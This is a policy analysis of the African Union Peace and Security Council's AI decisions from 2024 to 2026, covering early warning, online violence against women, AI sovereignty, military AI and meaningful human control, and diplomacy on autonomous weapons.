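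Amani Africa's *Monthly Digest on the AUPSC* for April 2026 called the outcome "largely abstract and declaratory". It mainly criticised the Council for not naming Sudan, although South Africa had cited UN findings during the open session that the violence in Darfur bore the hallmarks of genocide. Amani Africa considered the call for stronger early warning performative because of this omission.

The criticism also applies to automated detection. A UN fact-finding mission warned in April 2025 that the worst of Sudan's war might still be to come. In November Adama Dieng, the AU's special envoy on genocide prevention, said the risk of genocide was growing every day. Both warnings were public and came from people who knew the conflict in detail. More sensitive software would have added little, because the Council already had reason to act and did not even name Sudan.

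### Women and technology-facilitated violence

Eswatini chaired the 1334th session on 9 March 2026. The theme was women's leadership in addressing AI and "technology-facilitated violence", meaning abuse through digital tools, such as online harassment or fake sexual images. Speakers included the co-chair of FemWise-Africa, the AU's network of women mediators, and Liberata Mulamula, the AU's special envoy on Women, Peace and Security.

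In communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1334 (2026), the African Union Peace and Security Council named online harassment, misinformation, disinformation and sexual violence through the misuse of digital platforms as harms to women's credibility, reputation and safety. It said this damage makes it harder for women to lead or take part in peace processes.

The Council also linked the problem to unequal access to technology. According to Amani Africa, about 31–32% of women in Africa use the internet, compared with 42–43% of men. An early warning system that relies on social media will therefore pick up less of what women know about a conflict. In paragraph 5, the Council called for cheaper access, training, and investment in early warning tools developed by women.

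The main requests were:

| Paragraph | Request | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Put in place policies and laws to prevent technology-facilitated violence | Member states and AU institutions |
| 11 | Build a system to track AI-related risks within the Continental Early Warning System | The Commission |
| 14 | Cover AI-driven disinformation, deepfakes and online abuse in national action plans | Member states |
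| 17 | Support programmes that protect women leaders and strengthen their role in digital spaces | The special envoy's office |
| 20 | Include women's issues in the Common African Position on AI | The Commission, in particular the Advisory Group |

The Council set no deadline for any of these. It called for more funding, including from the AU's Peace Fund, but allocated none.

In the national action plans mentioned in paragraph 14, governments set out how they will apply Resolution 1325. More than 37 AU member states have one, so the Council was asking them to amend an existing plan, which is easier than writing a new policy. States with such plans had already discussed "digital threats" at an AU meeting in Benin in 2025, according to an account carried by allAfrica.

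A revised plan may still change little. Amani Africa had suggested adding indicators on technology-facilitated violence to the Continental Results Framework, which the AU uses to measure progress on Women, Peace and Security, but the Council left this out. Without indicators, the AU will find it hard to tell whether a government has acted on the problem or only added text about deepfakes to its plan.

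On 1 November 2026, Whitehead (2026) reported in *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* that the AU had called on countries to include AI-driven threats and technology-facilitated gender-based violence in their plans. This matches paragraph 14, so Whitehead may have been describing the March request rather than a new one.

In paragraph 8, the Council encouraged states to ratify the AU's convention on violence against women and girls. According to Amani Africa, this 2025 treaty explicitly criminalises "cyber violence", including deepfakes and the publication of private information to harass someone. The treaty can commit states more firmly than the action plans, but only those that ratify it.

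In paragraph 20, the Council instructed the Advisory Group to cover women's issues in the Common African Position, which was still in preparation. Amani Africa had wanted women leaders to strengthen the advisory mechanism itself, but the Council did not ask for this. *Is gender surviving Africa’s AI policy boom?*, published by the Association for Progressive Communications, a digital rights network, credits the Continental AI Strategy with a dedicated focus on gender equality, but argues that gender must also shape decisions on data, infrastructure, public procurement and remedies for discrimination. The Council's instruction may therefore not be enough, because the Advisory Group could satisfy it by adding a separate section on women and leaving the rest of the position unchanged.

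Amani Africa's *Monthly Digest on the AUPSC* (2026) for March welcomed the session because the Council had treated digital technology as a source of insecurity for women, as well as a tool for development. It found the communiqué weak on global technology platforms, accountability for their algorithms and cross-border regulation. This criticism is fair, because the Council asked companies to help bridge social, digital and economic divides but did not ask platforms to remove deepfakes, label them or report on how their systems spread abuse. According to Amani Africa's earlier brief, outrage increases engagement by 15–20%, which would give platforms a commercial reason to leave such material up.

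### Paragraph 11 and the 2024 proposal

Paragraph 11 closely follows a proposal that Amani Africa had made in June 2024 and that the Council had left out of its first AI communiqué. Both texts place the new system within the Continental Early Warning System, and much of the wording is the same:

| Element | Amani Africa, June 2024 | Paragraph 11, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "tracking and reporting on risks and threats to peace and security" | "tracking and reporting on risks and threats to Women Peace and Security" |
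| Whose use of AI | "by both state and non-state actors" | "by both state and non-state actors" |
| Purpose | "to enable the PSC to respond timely and effectively" | "to enable early action by the Council" |

The shared wording is too long and specific to be a coincidence. Paragraph 11 must derive from Amani Africa's text, a later document that repeated it, or an earlier source for both. The change in the first row points to copying, because "Women, Peace and Security" is the name of a policy agenda, and it makes little sense to track threats to an agenda. Someone probably took a sentence about threats to peace and security and adapted it to the theme of the session.

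The Council's secretariat, a member state, a Commission official or Amani Africa itself could have brought the wording into the draft. The match does not show which one did, why the Council accepted in 2026 what it had left out in 2024, or whether members discussed the paragraph. Amani Africa's brief for the March session did not repeat the proposal, so it was not the immediate source.

Paragraph 14 matches an Amani Africa text even more closely, but it is weaker evidence of influence. Its wording on national action plans is almost identical to a sentence in the brief that Amani Africa published only the day before the session, so Amani Africa may have based its forecast on a concept note or draft. A shared session document is much less likely to explain the match in paragraph 11, which came 21 months after the original proposal.

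Amani Africa had wanted the early warning system to track every risk that AI poses to peace and security, but the Council adapted the proposal to ask only for tracking of the risks related to women.

### Detection, surveillance and censorship

Several of these requests involve monitoring what people post online. There is a good case for this, because hate speech can make mass violence more likely and analysts cannot read millions of posts by hand. The international panel that investigated the Rwandan genocide concluded that it "did not have to happen", and the Council holds its April sessions partly because of the failure to prevent it. The AU's early warning system also cannot delete posts or arrest the people who write them.

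The Council wants early warning to support member states and the proposed research centre to inform them regularly, so the results may reach governments. In April 2026 it also encouraged member states to criminalise hate speech and genocide denial, without defining either. A government could label reports of abuses by its own army as ethnic disinformation and use the AU's data to find the people who posted them.

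The form of the data therefore affects who can use it. If the cyber units report that hostile posts about a community have doubled in one region, mediators can act without knowing who wrote them. A list of accounts would be more useful to the police. The Council's 2025 request allows for both.

The safeguards in the texts are general. In April 2025 the African Union Peace and Security Council reaffirmed the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but attached no protection for privacy or free expression to its request for automated detection. Its April 2026 call to monitor denial narratives has none either. The Council went somewhat further in its communiqué on women, where it called for the ethical use of AI and greater awareness of online rights, and cited the AU's data policy framework and the Malabo Convention as guidance. But only 16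 states had ratified the convention as of 2026, according to Amani Africa. None of the three texts provides for independent oversight, limits on how long the AU may keep data or a way for people to challenge a wrong result.

Amani Africa's human rights objections mainly concern technology that identifies and tracks people. In its June 2024 brief, it warned about the suppression of dissent but also counted AI-driven surveillance of criminal networks and insurgents among the benefits of AI. In its April 2026 digest, it criticised the Council's latest AI communiqué for lacking a human rights framework to address biometric surveillance, abuses of facial recognition and "digital authoritarian technologies".

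It did not extend these objections to the automated detection of speech. The same digest lists the 2025 request for the cyber units among the decisions that need follow-up but proposes no safeguards. This is a gap in its criticism, because software that finds coordinated ethnic propaganda could also find a coordinated protest campaign.

Paragraph 11 offers some protection because it covers states' use of AI. A tracking system could record a government's use of AI to monitor or discredit women journalists and activists, and bring it to the Council's attention. The Commission would then be reporting on the governments it serves, which would be politically difficult without a clear mandate and a deadline. Amani Africa did not include the tracking system in its lists of decisions to follow up from the March session.

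## The April 2026 session, military AI and what followed

Ethiopia chaired the Council in April 2026 and made AI the only item for ministers that month. The ministers met online on 16 April for the 1339th session, five weeks after the session on women and AI. Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, presided. Bankole Adeoye, the commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, read a statement on behalf of the Commission's chairperson. Three others briefed the ministers: Worku Gachena Negera, head of the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute; Samson Itodo, who now chaired the Advisory Group; and Bernardo Mariano Junior of the UN's technology office, who had also spoken in June 2024.

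Gedion called AI a strategic necessity, according to *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026), a report by the Ethiopian state news agency, ENA. He expected it to help with conflict prevention, early warning and mediation, and named disinformation, cybercrime and use by terrorist and criminal networks as the main risks. Ethiopia's ambassador to the AU, Hirut Zemene, presented her country's data-driven public safety systems as an achievement. In ENA's account, neither mentioned military use of AI.

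Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, who had chaired the 2025 session, was more worried about manipulated information. APA News reported that he thought it threatened elections and public trust, could inflame conflicts and complicated the work of peacekeepers. He proposed African mechanisms for monitoring, early warning and rapid response, systems to detect hate speech, and agreed ways of dealing with digital platforms. Algeria's minister for start-ups, Noureddine Ouadah, called for an integrated continental framework for governing AI, according to APS's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026).

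The communiqué does not include a rapid response mechanism or a paragraph on platforms. Other parts of it reflect national interests. The Council acknowledged an AI policy dialogue that Ethiopia had hosted and a start-up conference in Algiers. It also expressed support for Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, whom the AU Assembly had named its champion for AI and digital health in February 2026.

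### What the Council decided

In communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026), the African Union Peace and Security Council mostly repeated earlier requests and set no deadline for any of them.

| Earlier request | Treatment in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive study on AI (2024) | The Commission should speed up its completion (paragraph 7) |
| Common African Position on AI (2024 and 2025) | The Commission should speed up its completion (paragraph 7) |
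| Governance options and a report every six months (2024) | The Commission should submit "periodic" reports with recommendations on regulation (paragraph 19) |
| African Charter on AI (2025) | The Council "advocates" regulatory frameworks or a charter (paragraph 9) |
| African Fund for AI (2025) | The Commission should speed up its establishment (paragraph 14) |
| Centre of excellence (2025) | The Commission should "explore" its establishment (paragraph 16) |
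| Network of national AI centres (2025) | The Council encourages it (paragraph 17) |
| Watch Centre, academy, annual conclave and forum (2025) | No mention |
| Frameworks for AI in military operations (2024) | No mention |
| Common position on humanitarian law and AI (2024) | No mention |

Paragraph 7 confirms that the Commission had not finished the study or the common position almost two years after the first request. The Council noted progress on only one document, a "Policy Brief on AI for Peace, Security and Governance in Africa". It did not explain how the brief relates to the study, or how much of either the Commission had written.

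The change from six-monthly to periodic reports makes it harder to say when the Commission is late. The Council added the words "following due process" for both the fund and the centre. The phrase probably refers to the legal and financial approvals the AU needs before it creates a new body, and getting these would slow both projects.

The Council answered one of Amani Africa's complaints about the 2025 session by welcoming the Continental AI Strategy and asking member states to carry it out faster. But it dropped the appeal it had made at both earlier AI sessions to ratify the Malabo Convention. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, an article for Amani Africa, Dersso and Habu (2026) suggested that the Council look for ways to use the convention to strengthen AI governance.

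### AI sovereignty

The main new theme was AI sovereignty. The Council wanted Africa to "shape and control its AI technology" across the whole AI ecosystem. It did not define the term further, but in paragraph 10 it named three policies that governments should support.

- **Data localisation** requires companies to keep certain data in the place where they collected it. A foreign company that analyses patient records for a health ministry, for instance, would have to store them on local servers.
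- **Technology transfer** means that suppliers pass on knowledge as well as products, for example by training local engineers or licensing their designs.
- **Disclosure of source code** would let a government or regulator read the instructions that make up a program and look for security flaws or hidden functions.

The Council did not say whether data should stay in each country or only within Africa. Rules that keep data in each country could prevent a developer in Kenya from training a system on data from Senegal, which would undermine the common African effort the Council also wanted. Local storage also makes it easier for a government's own security services to reach the data. The Council listed privacy violations among the risks of AI but attached no privacy safeguards to localisation.

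Source code is useful for inspecting ordinary software, such as the program that runs a camera network. It reveals much less about a large AI model, whose behaviour depends mostly on numerical values learned from training data. The Council did not ask companies to disclose those values or the data. It also did not say what governments should do if a supplier refuses. Most African countries are small markets for a large technology company, so they would have more bargaining power if they negotiated together.

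The Council stressed the cultural purpose of the requested AI systems in African languages, but these systems also have a practical use in security. The AU can detect ethnic propaganda automatically only if its software can process the language the propaganda is in.

Computing capacity is the largest obstacle. Africa has about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Amani Africa's digest for April 2026, and Dersso and Habu note that nearly half of Africa's people have no electricity. A ministry might keep its data on a local server and still have to send it abroad for an AI system to process. The Council called for investment in electricity, data, computing and skills, but the only source of money it proposed was the fund, and it did not say how large the fund should be or who would pay into it.

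### The claim of a turn to realism

Amani Africa's digest described the session as a shift away from the Council's "techno-optimism" to a view that was "more realistic, if incomplete". Dersso and Habu made this the main argument of their June article. They cite a sentence in the preamble of the June 2024 communiqué, on AI's potential to promote peace, democracy and development, as evidence of the Council's earlier optimism. Their evidence for its realism is mainly sovereignty, African languages, ethical principles and human control.

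The sentence from 2024 is a weak basis for the comparison because, in the same communiqué, the African Union Peace and Security Council also referred to managing "associated risks and harm", asked the Commission to address AI-generated falsehoods, and wanted armed forces to comply with humanitarian law when they adopt AI. Dersso himself had described the session differently a year earlier. In *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights’ Focal Point*, Dersso (2025) wrote that the Council had requested a study of the "adverse impact" of AI, although the communiqué uses the more neutral phrase "impact and implications".

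In a March 2025 speech, the Commission's chairperson had also mentioned autonomous weapons and warned against AI becoming "a new tool for conflict among states" (African Union, 2025).

The Council became only slightly more sceptical about the uses of AI. In paragraph 11 of the 2026 communiqué, it asked the Commission to build AI into the Continental Early Warning System for data collection, risk mapping, scenario building and predictive analytics, a more detailed request than that of June 2024. It added a new caution, asking the Commission to proceed "progressively" and to consider ethics and limits on capacity. But it did not ask for the accuracy of the predictions to be tested, or mention the danger of false alarms that the Continental AI Strategy had described.

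The thesis is best supported on dependence. In 2024 the Council wanted developing countries to have equal access to AI products and services. By 2026 it wanted Africa to control the technology, and it listed the electricity, computing power, data and expertise that the continent lacked. This was a substantial change, and it described the problem realistically, though the Council was still optimistic about how quickly Africa could solve it.

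Amani Africa's digest also tempered its praise by criticising the Council for paying too little attention to the energy and water that data centres consume, and to the effect of automation on jobs in a young population. The first omission matters for sovereignty because more computing in Africa means more demand for scarce electricity. Dersso and Habu repeat these points more gently, as subjects the Council could consider. They also cite a projection that AI will add between $2.9 trillion and $4.8 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, without naming the reports it comes from. The lower figure is roughly the continent's entire annual output, so an article about realism had reason to question it.

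### The missing work on military AI

The Council was more specific about military AI in 2024 than in 2026. In 2024, it instructed the special rapporteur of the AU Commission on International Law to prepare a common position on humanitarian law and AI, and asked the AU Commission for frameworks to oversee AI in military operations. Neither appears to have published a draft by early December 2026.

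The AU Commission on International Law met in Addis Ababa from 11 to 22 May 2026. According to the African Union's summary (2026), its members examined studies on legal immunities, maritime piracy, environmental law, mining and petroleum, pandemics, coups, reparations for slavery and colonisation, and several other subjects. None of the studies named in the summary concerns AI or humanitarian law. The members discussed legal questions raised by technology and cyberspace only as part of a general discussion of changes in international law. They also discussed the commission's lack of money.

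The project seems likely to have stalled, because the Council set no deadline and appears not to have asked about the text since 2024. The rapporteur could instead still be working on a draft that was not ready for the session.

Amani Africa has not kept pressing for the legal position. Its April digest lists earlier decisions on AI but omits the one on the legal position. It lists the military frameworks but mistakenly describes them as a task for the Council itself. None of the four April 2026 decisions that Amani Africa marked for follow-up deals specifically with military AI.

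### What "meaningful human control" commits states to

In April 2026, the Council came closest to a rule for armed forces in paragraph 9, where it advocated the "progressive development" of frameworks or a charter for AI, in line with humanitarian law and "principles of meaningful human control". That phrase does not appear in the June 2024 communiqué.

Meaningful human control is the principle that people must keep real judgement over the use of force. A soldier who presses a button without knowing what the weapon will attack lacks this control. To apply the principle, a state would have to decide, among other things, what the operator must know about the weapon, which targets it may attack, for how long and over what area it may operate, and whether someone can stop it.

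The Council settled none of this. Paragraph 9 contains no definition, does not assign anyone to write the frameworks and does not require governments to change how they buy or use weapons. A member state could therefore use an autonomous weapon without breaching the paragraph, though it would still have to obey humanitarian law. The phrase matters mainly because African diplomats can now cite a Council decision when they argue for including human control in later texts.

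It is also compatible with quite different rules. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes growing support for a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and limit all others. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Council has not said whether it supports either approach.

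Amani Africa thought the reference to human control did not go far enough. The Council had expressed concern only about the "potential weaponization of AI". Amani Africa wanted it to recognise the implications of autonomous weapons, autonomous drones, algorithmic targeting and AI-driven military escalation, because drones were becoming a preferred weapon in African conflicts.

The word "potential" is hard to defend for military AI as a whole. Kayuni, who works in the office of Malawi's president and cabinet, wrote in *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and war crimes in Africa* (2026) that facial recognition, predictive analytics and drone surveillance were now common in African counter-terrorism and internal security operations. Dersso's 2025 submission cites armed drones used by Islamic State in West Africa, but a person may pilot such a drone throughout its flight, so its use is not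 evidence of an autonomous weapon.

Algorithmic targeting raises a separate problem because the software can suggest a target and leave the final decision to a person. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces to identify targets in Iran in early 2026. At the UN meeting it describes, held in Geneva in June, many participants warned that such tools speed up decisions and leave less time for informed judgement. An officer who approves a list of targets in seconds has hardly any meaningful control, despite formally making the decision. Paragraph 9 would be much more useful if the Council had said that its principle covers this case.

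### A common position on autonomous weapons

No common African position on autonomous weapons appears to exist. Several texts and events come close to the subject, but none amounts to a policy on these weapons that AU member states have agreed:

- The 2024 position on cyberspace has a section on humanitarian law, as Digital Watch records, but applies only to cyberspace.
- Dersso's submission to the UN presents the views of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. It argues that military AI must respect the right of peoples to peace, and that rules should also cover the mining of African minerals for the technology. Member states did not negotiate it.
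- The African Group brings together African states' diplomats at the UN. In February 2025 Egypt, then its chair, hosted a workshop on AI and humanitarian law at its mission, according to the United Nations (2025). The workshop was an exchange of views among legal advisers, diplomats and other experts.
- Algeria told UN consultations that autonomous weapons pose "fundamental threats" to the international legal order, as Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* noted. It spoke for itself.

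A declaration by one of Africa's regional blocs would also represent only that bloc's members.

The lack of a position has become a greater disadvantage because international talks have advanced. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). States then met in Geneva in November to review the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of arms. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reported that they agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft the text, but the states did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

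An African position would therefore have to be ready well before November 2028 to influence the result. If it took as long as the cyberspace position, a text begun in January 2027 would be ready around March 2028, after the experts had already been negotiating for more than a year. African states can take part individually in the meantime, but they may end up supporting different rules.

On 19 April 2026, three days after the AI session, the Council told the Commission to prepare a matrix of Common African Positions on peace and security. According to Amani Africa's April digest, the African members of the UN Security Council will use the matrix as a reference when they take decisions. The Commission would have no position on AI to include until it finishes the one the Council first requested in June 2024.

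### Early warning in August 2026

The African Union Peace and Security Council moved faster on early warning. On 24 August 2026, under Algeria's chairmanship, it held its 1364th session, on coordination between the Continental Early Warning System and four other bodies: the AU Counter Terrorism Centre, the police cooperation body AFRIPOL, the intelligence services' committee CISSA, and the African Peer Review Mechanism, through which states assess each other's governance.

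The Council approved prototypes of a continental threat-mapping tool and of an early warning system on governance. It also approved a "trigger model" meant to connect warnings to predefined thresholds for action. The Council wanted another look at the threat-mapping tool and the rules for applying the trigger model before their launch, so neither was in operation yet.

The August communiqué does not mention AI, and nothing in it shows that the prototypes of the new risk-mapping tool contain any. The Commission may well add AI to the tool, since the Council asked in April for AI to be used in risk mapping.

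The safeguards in the text protect governments. The Council stressed that the tools must respect national ownership, involve constant consultation with member states, and not become an "external monitoring or punitive instrument". It provided for data-sharing protocols but did not mention privacy or the rights of people whose data the police and intelligence services might contribute. The Council had invoked sovereignty in April mainly to argue for African control over technology and data, but in August it did so to reassure governments about scrutiny by the AU's own institutions. That reassurance could also weaken the system the Council had requested in March 2026 to track AI-related risks to women, which was supposed to cover use by states.

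### The retreat with the European Union

AI then became a subject of the Council's regular talks with the EU's Political and Security Committee, which is made up of ambassadors from the EU member states. The two bodies opened their ninth joint retreat in Addis Ababa on 5 November 2026. According to allAfrica (2026), AI governance in relation to peace and security was one of four priority topics, alongside maritime security, terrorism, and Women, Peace and Security. Antonin Bieke, Côte d'Ivoire's ambassador and the Council's chair that month, led the retreat with Lene Mandel Vensild, the EU committee's chair.

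The previous retreat, in October 2025, had focused on peace support operations, maritime security and hybrid threats, according to the *Joint Communiqué* published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Hybrid threats can include disinformation, so AI may have come up, but it was not a separate topic.

The two sides then held their formal annual meeting on 6 November and issued a joint communiqué (EEAS, *Joint Communiqué*, 2026). The Council entered these talks without an agreed African position on AI. European governments could help with money and expertise, as Germany did for the cyberspace position, but African states would still have to decide what they want from AI suppliers and which military uses to prohibit. The Council appears to have held no later session devoted to AI by early December 2026.
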